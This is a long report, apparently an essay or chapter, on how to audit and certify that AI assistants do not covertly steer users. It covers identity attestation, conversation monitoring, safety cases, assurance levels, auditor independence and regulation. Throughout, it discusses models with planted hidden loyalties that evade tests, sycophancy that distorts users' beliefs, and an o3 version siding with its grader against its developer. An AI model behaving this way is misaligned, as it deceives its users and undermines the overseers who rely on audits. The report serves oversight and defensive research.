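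At 6.4 cents per conversation, proving every conversation of an assistant that has 100 million a day would cost $6.4 million a day, and more if its model were larger than Qwen. The operator could instead commit to every conversation as it happens and prove a random one in a thousand that someone else picks afterwards. This would cost about $6,400 a day. If the operator used a different model in 70 conversations a day, the checks would have a 95% chance of catching it within about 43 days.

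None of these methods shows that the model is harmless. If the certified model has a secret loyalty that the audit missed, its outputs will still match, its attestation will be valid and its proofs will pass. A proof would also have passed for Grok's answers about South Africa, since the model produced them from the prompt it received. For a verifier to detect a change to the system prompt, the operator would have to commit to the prompt as well.

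### Monitoring real conversations

Identity checks can't show how an unchanged model behaves with new users, topics and web pages. Finding out requires examining real conversations, but most users would object to strangers reading theirs. Anthropic addresses this with a tool, first called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, in which Claude reads the conversations and researchers see only counts and summaries of large groups.

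In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgements with Claude's, or taking over decisions that depend on their own values. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest from none to severe.

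The most common kind of severe potential was for distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Claude was usually agreeing with what the user already believed, for example by confirming their belief that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them.

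These rates measure potential. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Signs that a user had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values, such as regret over sending a message Claude had written, appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. The study covered only Claude and looked at each conversation separately. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

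The study found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. The rise roughly coincided with new Claude models, but the mix of users who gave ratings may also have changed. Users rated the flagged conversations more favorably than average, so training on user approval could make the problem worse.

The disempowerment ratings don't measure covert influence, because they don't record whose interest an answer served. To detect covert influence, the monitor would have to count how often the assistant recommends each company or supports each political party, and look for jumps after an update. A count of topics that users hadn't raised would have caught Grok's repeated mentions of South Africa almost at once.

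Anthropic's later study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows how much an update can change an assistant's behavior. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations about relationships. In a test that continued real conversations where earlier models had flattered the user, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often on relationships as Opus 4.6. An update could also double the rate.

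Classifiers can cover more conversations than sampling can. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built detectors for eight risky behaviours, such as urging the user to stay because the assistant would be lonely. A cheap classifier picks out suspicious replies and a language model checks them. On human-labelled replies, averaged over the eight behaviours, 86% of the flags were correct and the system found 76% of the cases. The labelled set deliberately included many positive cases, so a larger share of the flags would probably be false in ordinary use. On a public collection of real conversations, the classifier cut calls to the language model by 97.1%, which could make it affordable to screen every conversation.

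Outsiders have begun to get access to such data. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) ran in spring 2026, groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 conversations and could publish results that embarrassed the company. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the groups never saw the conversations themselves, and that the data excluded business customers and software that other companies built on Claude. An auditor of a bank's assistant would need those excluded conversations.

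The privacy rules also hide rare behaviour, because the tool drops any group with too few conversations or users. If a loyalty appeared in 0.7 conversations per million, as in the earlier example, a sample of 1.5 million would contain about one, and the tool would drop it. The wording of the questions also affects the results. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. An audit of loyalty should use another company's model to read the conversations, in case Claude shares the loyalty.

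Transcripts can't show whether an answer changed someone's mind, so Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they have received guidance. A certifier could go further by keeping the certified version running for a small random share of consenting users, giving everyone else the update, and asking both groups about their beliefs and choices. Unlike ordinary monitoring, this would assign users to versions at random, so comparing the groups would reveal influence that the update added. It would not reveal a slant that both versions share.

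Incident reports can reveal problems that sampling misses. Users need a button for reporting suspected steering, and the certifier should receive the reports at the same time as the company. Staff need a similar way to report, because an employee may be the only person who sees an unauthorised change to a prompt. Each report should record the model version, the system prompt and any web pages the assistant read, or the certifier may not be able to reproduce the answer.

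### A vendor's continuing control as a security risk

Large buyers already worry about what a vendor can do to a model after the sale. On 25 September 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could continue to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

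Anthropic says it had asked for assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

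The security argument is about what Anthropic could do, so it would apply to any vendor that can change a model its customers depend on. Good test results don't rebut it, because the vendor could change the model after the tests. A buyer could run a frozen copy on its own hardware, accept only updates that a certifier has checked, and use attestation to confirm that nothing else is running. But the buyer would then get safety fixes later than everyone else, and any loyalty already in the frozen copy would stay there.

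### When the certificate lapses

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Major events such as a new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. They don't specify a rule for each part of an assistant, but the table gives a plausible set of rules for covert influence.

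| Change | Effect on the certificate | What to test again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New or fine-tuned weights | Void | Everything |
| Compressed weights or new serving software | Suspended | Identity, plus a sample of the behavioural tests |
| System prompt | Suspended until the certifier has read it | The topics it mentions and a random sample of others |
| New tool or kind of memory | Doesn't cover the new feature | Conversations that use it |
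| New search provider or ranking rule | Doesn't cover answers based on web searches | Planted pages with the company names swapped |
| New advertiser, sponsor or owner | Void until users know about the new interest | Matched comparisons for that interest |
| Broken signature scheme | Attestation no longer counts | Identity, by another method |

Any fine-tuning should void the certificate, because fine-tuning can plant a loyalty and old test results don't carry over. Compression is less suspicious, but Sable's 86.3% shows that a change in arithmetic alone can alter many of a model's word choices. Ordinary changes to web pages shouldn't affect the certificate, or it would lapse constantly. The certifier can repeat the planted-page test each month instead.

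Strict rules could discourage urgent repairs, because a company might hesitate to remove a dangerous instruction if it would lose its certificate by doing so. A company should be free to return to the last certified version at any time, which would have been enough to fix Grok in May. For other emergency fixes, the certificate could stay provisionally valid for a few days while the certifier runs the partial tests.

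The certifier should be able to revoke the certificate without the company's consent, and the contract should require the company to report every change listed in the table. The developer and the operator should each be able to suspend the certificate, since either may discover a problem first. A buyer can't revoke it for everyone but can stop using the assistant. Each certificate should expire after a short period, perhaps 90 days, unless the certifier renews it. Otherwise a company could keep an outdated certificate by failing to report a change.

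Revoking the certificate comes too late to protect people who used the assistant between the change and its discovery. The operator should keep a dated record of every version so that it can identify these people and tell them what changed and whose interest the change served. Someone who moved their pension on the assistant's advice, for example, may still have time to move it back.

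## The written case for certification and who checks it

The auditor now has results from a persuasion experiment and a search for hidden loyalties, a report on the training data, and some signed attestations. Each covers a different part of the claim that the assistant does not covertly influence its users. Someone has to write out the argument that connects them, because a reader can't tell from the separate reports whether together they support the whole claim.

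### Safety cases

In engineering, a safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Six British industries present their safety evidence this way, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI.

In their version, the developer describes the whole system and its setting, then lists specific outcomes that must not happen instead of vaguely promising that nothing will go wrong. The developer also justifies any assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts, and assesses each part alone before looking at how the parts could go wrong together. For covert influence, one forbidden outcome might be that the assistant recommends a fund because the bank earns more from it. One assumption might be that only three named employees can change the system prompt. A model and a search tool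 that are each harmless alone might together present a company's ranking of itself as neutral advice.

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the claim to be certified at the top. Below it are narrower claims, with arguments for why they would establish the top one, and each branch ends in evidence, such as a test result or a contract. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) draws such a tree for manipulation and marks the conditions under which each argument works. For example, 3,000 clean conversations support the claim that an assistant has no hidden loyalty only if a loyalty would have shown up in conversations like those. Writing that condition into the tree makes it much harder to overlook.

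But the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, and may leave out a threat without anyone noticing. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that a separate group of experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft. The two groups would answer each other over several rounds, and the regulator would decide after considering both cases, much as a court does. To keep the process fair, regulators could pay for the risk case. For an assistant, the experts writing the risk case might look for a likely beneficiary of covert influence that the auditor never tested for.

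### Could the assistant manipulate people, and would it?

Clymer and colleagues explain the main kinds of safety argument by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. He may be an infant who can't walk, or he may be an adult who doesn't steal. An inability argument is like the first explanation, because it holds that the model couldn't do the harm even if it tried. A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could do the harm but won't. (Their other two kinds correspond to locking the robber up and to taking a security firm's word that the diamond is safe.)

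Dassanayake and colleagues worked out what each argument would require for manipulation. They were worried about a model persuading its developer's staff to weaken security, so a certifier of a public assistant has to adapt their tests. For an inability argument, testers would take a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests and have it try to manipulate people. They would need to show, with 99% confidence, that it succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. By the zero-failure bound, that takes about 4,600 attempts per task with no successes.

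No leading model would come close if the task were to change someone's opinion or investment. In the finance study by Akbulut and colleagues, the model persuaded most of the people who had preferred a different fund. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that six models had success rates of 82% to 99% at reversing attitudes in an experiment. Its definition of persuasion includes changing the opinions of other models, so those rates may not apply to people, but the finance result alone is enough to defeat the argument.

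Covert influence can be as simple as mentioning one fund first, so it doesn't help much to show that a model lacks some skill that elaborate manipulation requires, such as long-term planning or understanding what other people believe. Dassanayake and colleagues thought in 2025 that developers could still argue that a model was unable to manipulate people, but the threat they considered was talking an engineer into stealing a model's weights, which is much harder than shifting an opinion. They may have been right about that threat. For covert influence, an inability argument can still work for a very limited product, like a bot that only reads out a bank's opening hours.

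A trustworthiness argument must show that the model behaves well wherever testers can reliably judge its behaviour, and that it will go on behaving well after release. Clymer and colleagues identify two threats to the second claim. The model may meet a rare input that testers never tried, or real use may differ systematically from the tests. A secret loyalty can pose both threats, because the condition that activates it may be rare and may exclude anything that looks like a test.

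They also consider models that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave after a trigger. They suggest that developers could filter out training data that outsiders have poisoned, and could demonstrate strong internal security to rule out a malicious insider. This is sensible, but it assumes that the company wants to keep the loyalty out. Good security doesn't protect against a loyalty that the company's management ordered.

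Dassanayake and colleagues suggest two sources of evidence for trustworthiness. One is the honeypot, a simulated situation in which the model has an opportunity and a reason to manipulate someone. The other is the training record, which may show that the developer penalised manipulation and that it became less frequent. A model could behave well in both honeypots and training if it recognised the situation, and Dassanayake and colleagues conclude that current evidence is too weak for a safety case to rest on trustworthiness.

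Inspecting the training run may provide better evidence. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions of a model, the data it trained on, and what the developer did about warning signs. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* summarises Apollo's proposal and gives an example from a training run of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. An auditor looking for a loyalty could compare versions in the same way. If a model began to favour one politician between two saved versions, the auditor would need to search only the data added between them.

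The trustworthiness argument is much stronger for habits such as flattery, which a certifier can measure directly in ordinary conversations.

### A worked tree for a general assistant

If a company wanted to certify a general-purpose assistant, its top claim would be that, in the listed uses, this version doesn't steer users or third parties towards undisclosed ends by more than the published margin. An argument that the assistant is unable to steer people this way would fail, so the case rests on the five narrower claims below, all of which must be true.

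| Claim | Evidence | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company has disclosed every end it gave the assistant | System prompt, training guidelines, advertising contracts, staff interviews | The company may withhold a document |
| Ordinary conversations contain no slant above the margin | Matched comparisons, equivalence tests on people, monitoring | The tests cover few topics and use stand-ins for the reference version |
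| No hidden loyalty appears in rare conditions (the weakest branch) | Searches for listed principals, white-box tools, screening of training data, trials on planted loyalties | The principal may not be on the list, the model may recognise tests, and real loyalties may be harder to find than planted ones |
| Emails, purchases and negotiations don't pass on a slant | Samples of each, repeated with the names swapped | Few experiments have measured the effect on recipients |
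| Users get the version that the auditor tested | Attestation that includes the system prompt, comparisons of outputs, a log of changes | Web pages and memories keep changing |

Because the top claim needs all five, the doubts about them accumulate. If dᵢ is the probability that claim i is false, then

P(top claim false) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅.

Suppose the doubts are 1%, 2%, 3%, 2% and 1%, in the order of the table. The total could then be as high as 9%. The 3% for a possible hidden loyalty would remain even with perfect evidence for the other four claims, so extra money should go there first. It is also the least reliable number. A 5% suspicion falls to roughly 3% when an audit as sensitive as Anthropic's automated agent finds nothing, provided that real loyalties resemble planted ones.

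If all the tests went well, the strongest sentence that the certifier could honestly sign might be this:

> In October and November 2026, we tested this version in English, with its current system prompt, on the nine topics listed. On every topic, its average effect on users' opinions was within 5 points of the comparison versions' effect. We found no loyalty to any of the 25 people and companies listed, using methods that detected 7 of 10 loyalties planted in similar models.

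The sentence has to read "found no loyalty", not "has no loyalty", because the certifier doesn't know what the search missed. The certificate should add that the search would probably have missed a loyalty to anyone who wasn't on the list. The contract should forbid the company to shorten the sentence, for example to "certified free of covert influence".

### How sure, and who has to show it

The standard of proof is how sure someone has to be before accepting a claim. In most civil cases, a court has to find the claim more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally avoid expressing the criminal standard as a number, but people who give one often choose something above 90%.

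Neither the civil nor the criminal standard of proof works for a certificate if it applies only to the final probability. Someone who thinks that 5% of assistants have a secret loyalty is already 95% sure that a given assistant has none. That would meet the civil standard, and perhaps the criminal one, before anyone runs a test. A certifier also needs a minimum standard for the evidence itself, such as an audit that has found at least 90% of planted loyalties.

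Auditors' standards are more useful because they describe how much work supports an opinion. Limited assurance means the auditor made a modest set of checks and found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. Reasonable assurance means the auditor gathered enough evidence to state, with high but not absolute confidence, that the claim is right in all important respects. The sentence above comes close to reasonable assurance about opinions on the nine topics, but gives only limited assurance about loyalties.

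A separate question is who bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In the earlier example, an audit flags 45 assistants with a hidden behaviour and 95 without one, so a flagged assistant has a 32% chance of having a hidden behaviour. If a critic had to prove by the civil standard that the assistant has one, it would keep its certificate. If the company had to prove that the assistant is sound, a 32% chance would be far too high, and the certifier would have to investigate further or refuse certification.

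NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, places the burden of proof on developers and others who release AI systems. That seems right for covert influence, since the company holds the contracts, prompts and training data, and users mostly can't notice the influence. But nobody can prove that an assistant is free of hidden loyalties under every possible condition. A fair rule would require the company to provide access and pay for a search with an agreed level of sensitivity. After that, a critic would need specific evidence to reopen the case.

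How sure the certifier needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the assistant is bad, F the cost of a false certificate, and R the cost of refusing a sound assistant. Certifying has an expected cost of pF, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. Certifying is better when

p < R/(F + R).

If a false certificate is 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the certifier should accept at most a 5% chance that the assistant covertly influences its users. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%.

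A false certificate may be worse than none, because people who trust it lower their guard, and in the persuasion experiments suspicion seemed to protect people somewhat. A scandal over a false certificate would also damage trust in every other certificate. But refusing to certify a sound assistant costs its maker sales and may send users to an assistant that nobody has checked. Refusal does much more harm if the law requires a certificate before release, because it then keeps the product off the market. NTIA reports concerns that such a requirement would favour large established companies, which can afford the process more easily than start-ups can.

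The certifier can often avoid both mistakes by narrowing what the certificate covers. If an assistant did well on tests for commercial steering but the search for political loyalties was inadequate, the certificate could cover only shopping advice.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust. The table lists each level's main features, with loose estimates of cost.

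| Level | Access and duration | Cost | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions and a few internal documents, for weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documentation | Gaps between documents and practice, any intentional concealment | Available |
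| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews, for months | $1 million or more | Negligence, cherry-picked results, basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, training data and any staff member, for several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
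| AAL-4, very high | AAL-3 access plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections, continuously | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues described AAL-3 as very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible, so the table's costs for those levels are for services nobody could yet buy.

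They would audit the whole company, because an audit that is right about one product can still mislead people about the rest. A developer has many versions of its models, including custom ones for particular customers. An auditor might correctly find that the public chatbot has no secret loyalty, while the version the company built for a foreign ministry has one.

### Which level could rule out a loyalty to the developer?

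Some claims need a higher assurance level than others. One is the claim that an assistant has no secret loyalty to its developer, because the developer would benefit from that loyalty and also controls the evidence. AAL-1 auditors take the company's written statements largely at face value. A company that had trained its assistant to be secretly loyal could deny it, and the auditor could compare the denial only with the model's answers.

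AAL-2 auditors base their conclusions mainly on what they check directly, but they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are typical. A deceptive company could leave the few hundred relevant documents out of the training data it hands over. The lowest suitable level is therefore AAL-3, where auditors can examine all the training data and question anyone. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* notes that in the auditing game where three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, the team that failed could only query the model.

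Even AAL-3 might not satisfy a government that regards the developer as an adversary. Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party wouldn't rely on AAL-3 in very high-stakes situations. They reserve those situations for AAL-4, which they compare to the checks countries use to verify arms control treaties.

The levels mainly measure how well auditors can tell whether a company is hiding something. AAL-3 is necessary for this claim but not sufficient, because the tools for finding a loyalty in the weights are unreliable, and an auditor with every file might still miss one.

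If a rogue employee planted a loyalty, the company would want to find it and would have no reason to mislead the auditor, so AAL-2 could provide useful evidence. A certifier with only AAL-1 access could still sign a statement such as "in three weeks of testing, we found no sign that the assistant favours its developer's products", which gives limited assurance about a visible slant.

Auditors at every level benefit from keeping their questions secret, because a developer who knows which principals the auditors are testing can train the model to pass. In summer 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage heads, tested a way to do this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to MINT Lab, both sides approved the code and then sent encrypted material to a secure enclave, so that Google couldn't see the questions and AVERI couldn't see the weights.

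The trial used general safety questions, not tests for loyalty, and the model was small enough to run on one GPU. AVERI also had to accept some Google code that it couldn't inspect, and Google's services signed the attestation. An auditor who suspected Google of planting a loyalty would therefore still have had to trust Google on both the code and the attestation. The computing overhead was under 5%, but the legal agreements and code reviews took a lot of work.

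### Who pays and who picks the auditor

Companies usually pay for their own audits, so an auditor that might lose its next contract over an unfavourable report has a reason to be lenient. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They would also require a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

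AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, and took no payment for the Gemini trial, but it accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Brundage has suggested that the industry could pay into a common fund, or that companies could pay for an audit but not choose the auditor.

Letting the company choose its auditor is probably the more serious problem. If a regulator or a lottery assigned the auditor, the company could still pay for the audit but couldn't reward leniency. But few organisations can audit a leading model, and an assigned auditor may not know the company's systems, especially if auditors change often. A longer fixed term that the company couldn't end early would let auditors build up knowledge without having to please the company.

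One argument for the usual arrangement is that an auditor who approves a bad product may lose all its other clients. This deterrent is weaker for covert influence than for faulty brakes, because people who are covertly influenced seldom find out. An auditor might approve a slanted assistant for years before anyone noticed. Outside funding isn't a complete solution either, since a foundation or a government may have its own views about what an assistant should say.

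### When the government is the tester

A government could test models itself, which would avoid the problem of payment. The Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, argues that this creates another conflict of interest if the testers work for the executive branch. The Commerce Department, for example, both tests models, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and decides on export licences for the chips that developers need. Other executive agencies enforce competition law and buy AI for the military. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies.

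The think tank accepts that these agencies would want to catch a model that secretly served its developer or a foreign state. But it worries about a model that favours the president or another senior official, which the agencies have much less reason to look for. No official would have to order this, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. Testing also gives officials the access they would need to shape a model's behaviour.

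A recent executive order increases that access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, developers can volunteer their most capable models for up to 30 days of review by federal agencies before wider release. The agencies also help choose which outside partners get early access. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, another think tank, warned that the government could use such powers against companies in conflict with it.

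The Foundation for American Innovation proposes that Congress create an evaluator outside the executive branch, either in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in a new body. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use and publish its results where possible. This might help developers too, because a company under pressure to plant a hidden loyalty in a model could truthfully reply that the evaluator would probably catch it.

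This argument is persuasive about loyalty to officials, but relying on Congress alone has problems. The majority party in Congress has its own candidates to promote and its own power over AI companies, and the same party may hold the presidency. Intelligence agencies have classified knowledge of foreign attackers that a congressional office might not get. Apollo Research, METR and AVERI have all evaluated leading models, so the think tank's claim that every institution positioned to do this is in the executive branch is overstated. But private evaluators need the developers' permission.

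A better arrangement would have at least two evaluators that answer to different people, each with its own list of principals and its own secret tests. An official who wanted a loyal model would then have to influence both. The extra cost is probably worth it for an assistant that government staff use every day, but hard to justify for most others.

### What companies and Congress have committed to

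On 29 September 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own.

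According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a more detailed proposal. The bill, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The verifier would report to the government and the company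 at the same time, at least every six months.

For the annual audit, neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and payment couldn't depend on the result. But the company would still choose both its auditor and its verifier. A Commerce Department official would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences, so the conflict of interest that worries the Foundation for American Innovation would extend to private auditors too. The Government Accountability Office would only report each year on the market for verifiers, including how independent they are.

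The table shows whether the accord or the bill covers the subject of a certificate of no covert influence.

| Measure | Risks it names | Manipulation of users | Hidden loyalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways | Not named | Not named |
| FRONTIER Act | Incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, or loss of control | Not named, though a very large fraud could count | Not named, but companies must report unauthorised changes to weights |

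The accord asks companies to monitor their models' "alignment", which an auditor could reasonably take to include hidden loyalties. But the companies' December commitment links alignment to models entering systems unexpectedly, so an auditor could also ignore hidden loyalties and still comply with the accord.

The bill would cover some attempts to plant a loyalty. If an employee altered a model's weights without permission, the company would have to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. A loyalty that management approved wouldn't count as unauthorised. An assistant that quietly favoured one candidate in an election would also fall outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, because it would cause neither mass injury nor property damage.

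People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and they would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the usual civil and criminal ones. This protection might encourage more auditors to enter a small market, but it also reduces the penalty for careless work. It covers only catastrophic risks, so a company that certified that an assistant does not covertly influence its users could not rely on it.

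Illinois has gone further than Congress by passing its law. MINT Lab reports that, from 2028, the law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries.

Until a law or standard explicitly covers covert influence, the auditors' contracts will determine whether anyone checks for it. The six companies have to hire their auditors this month, and any company could add a search for hidden loyalties to its contract. Google would find it easiest to add a test for manipulation, since its safety framework already lists manipulation as a severe risk and its researchers have run experiments that an auditor could repeat.

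## Deciding which assistants need how much proof

An audit thorough enough to look for hidden loyalties can cost several million dollars a year, far more than most companies that build an assistant could pay. Someone therefore has to decide which assistants need that much proof.

One approach bases the amount of proof required on the job a company sells the assistant to do. An AI lawyer or therapist would need strong proof, and an AI clerk or shop assistant would need little. The alternative bases it on the risk created by how people actually use the assistant, whatever the company calls it. Existing rules mix the two, and few deal with covert influence directly.

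### A proposal to certify legal assistants

Many people go to court without a lawyer, and in many places only lawyers may give them legal advice. *Certifying Legal AI Assistants for Unrepresented Litigants* (Bonardi and Branting, 2024) proposes that regulators exempt AI assistants from this restriction once an independent body has certified them.

The certificate would cover separate tasks, such as predicting the outcome of a case or drafting a petition, instead of the whole job of a lawyer. For each task, the certifier would choose a public set of test questions and a minimum accuracy. Let A be the average value of correct advice, B the average cost of wrong advice, and α the assistant's accuracy. The advice does more good than harm if αA > (1 − α)B, which means

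α > B/(A + B).

If wrong advice does twice as much harm as correct advice does good, the assistant has to be right more than two thirds of the time. A classifier would sort each question by task, and the assistant would have to tell the user if it wasn't certified for that task. This is a sensible precaution, because people will ask about tasks the certificate doesn't cover.

Accuracy is a poor test of covert influence. An assistant that is right 95% of the time could pass an accuracy test even if every wrong answer favoured landlords over tenants. Bonardi and Branting focus on accuracy because the restrictions on legal advice exist to protect people from wrong answers. To test for covert influence, a certifier would also have to check whether the errors favour anyone.

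### What the EU's rules cover

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, which National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes as prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems that must be transparent with users, and everything else. The main list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes recruitment, credit scoring, and life and health insurance pricing. The entries most relevant to covert influence concern courts and elections.

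The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of high-risk systems, such as a tool that drafts a judge's decision in a small claims case and a chatbot that a political party uses to win over voters. It excludes a chatbot that only tells people when and where to vote. It also excludes a program that drafts slogans for a party to review and send out itself, although slanted text can influence readers just as well when a person passes it on.

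The Commission has also issued draft guidelines on the whole high-risk category. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the draft covers systems intended to influence elections, rather than every system that could. A general-purpose chatbot can stay outside the category by declining to give voting advice, but one without this safeguard may count as a voter-advice tool. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* adds that a disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes a high-risk use. Even so, the classification still depends mainly on how the company presents the product's purpose.

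The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys to 2 August 2028. The Commission plans to finish its guidelines by the end of 2026.

The Act's ban on manipulation, in contrast, has applied since 2 February 2025, whatever the assistant is used for. *Article 5* prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

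But the technique must also cause significant harm or be likely to, and an assistant that cost each of its customers a few dollars might not meet that condition. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately. Akbulut and colleagues say the voluntary code of practice for those models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, and that testers should count attempts as well as outcomes, because testers can observe a model's behaviour before release.

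### Companion chatbots in California and Washington

US states have started by regulating chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts any bot that a business uses only for customer service, productivity or a few similar purposes. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

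California's law does not ban manipulative ways of keeping users engaged, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular independent audits, but late amendments removed that requirement, according to the California Legislature's final-vote analysis, *SB 243* (2025).

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a similar law in Oregon. A customer-service bot loses its exemption from the Washington law if it both sustains a relationship with users and produces answers likely to stir their emotions. The bill as first introduced would have exempted all customer-service and financial systems.

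Washington's law also requires operators to take reasonable measures against eight manipulative techniques, including excessive praise meant to create attachment and feigned loneliness when a user wants to leave. These measures protect only minors, so a chatbot that sends a lonely adult messages pleading with them not to log off would not break that part of the law. Neither state requires operators to disclose whose interests the chatbot's advice serves.

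### What job labels miss

People use general assistants for therapy and politics, even when the assistants aren't labeled for those uses. Users asked for personal guidance in 3.8% of the Claude conversations Anthropic sampled in spring 2026. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would get 3.8 million such requests daily. In July 2025, people were asking Grok 4 about Israel and abortion.

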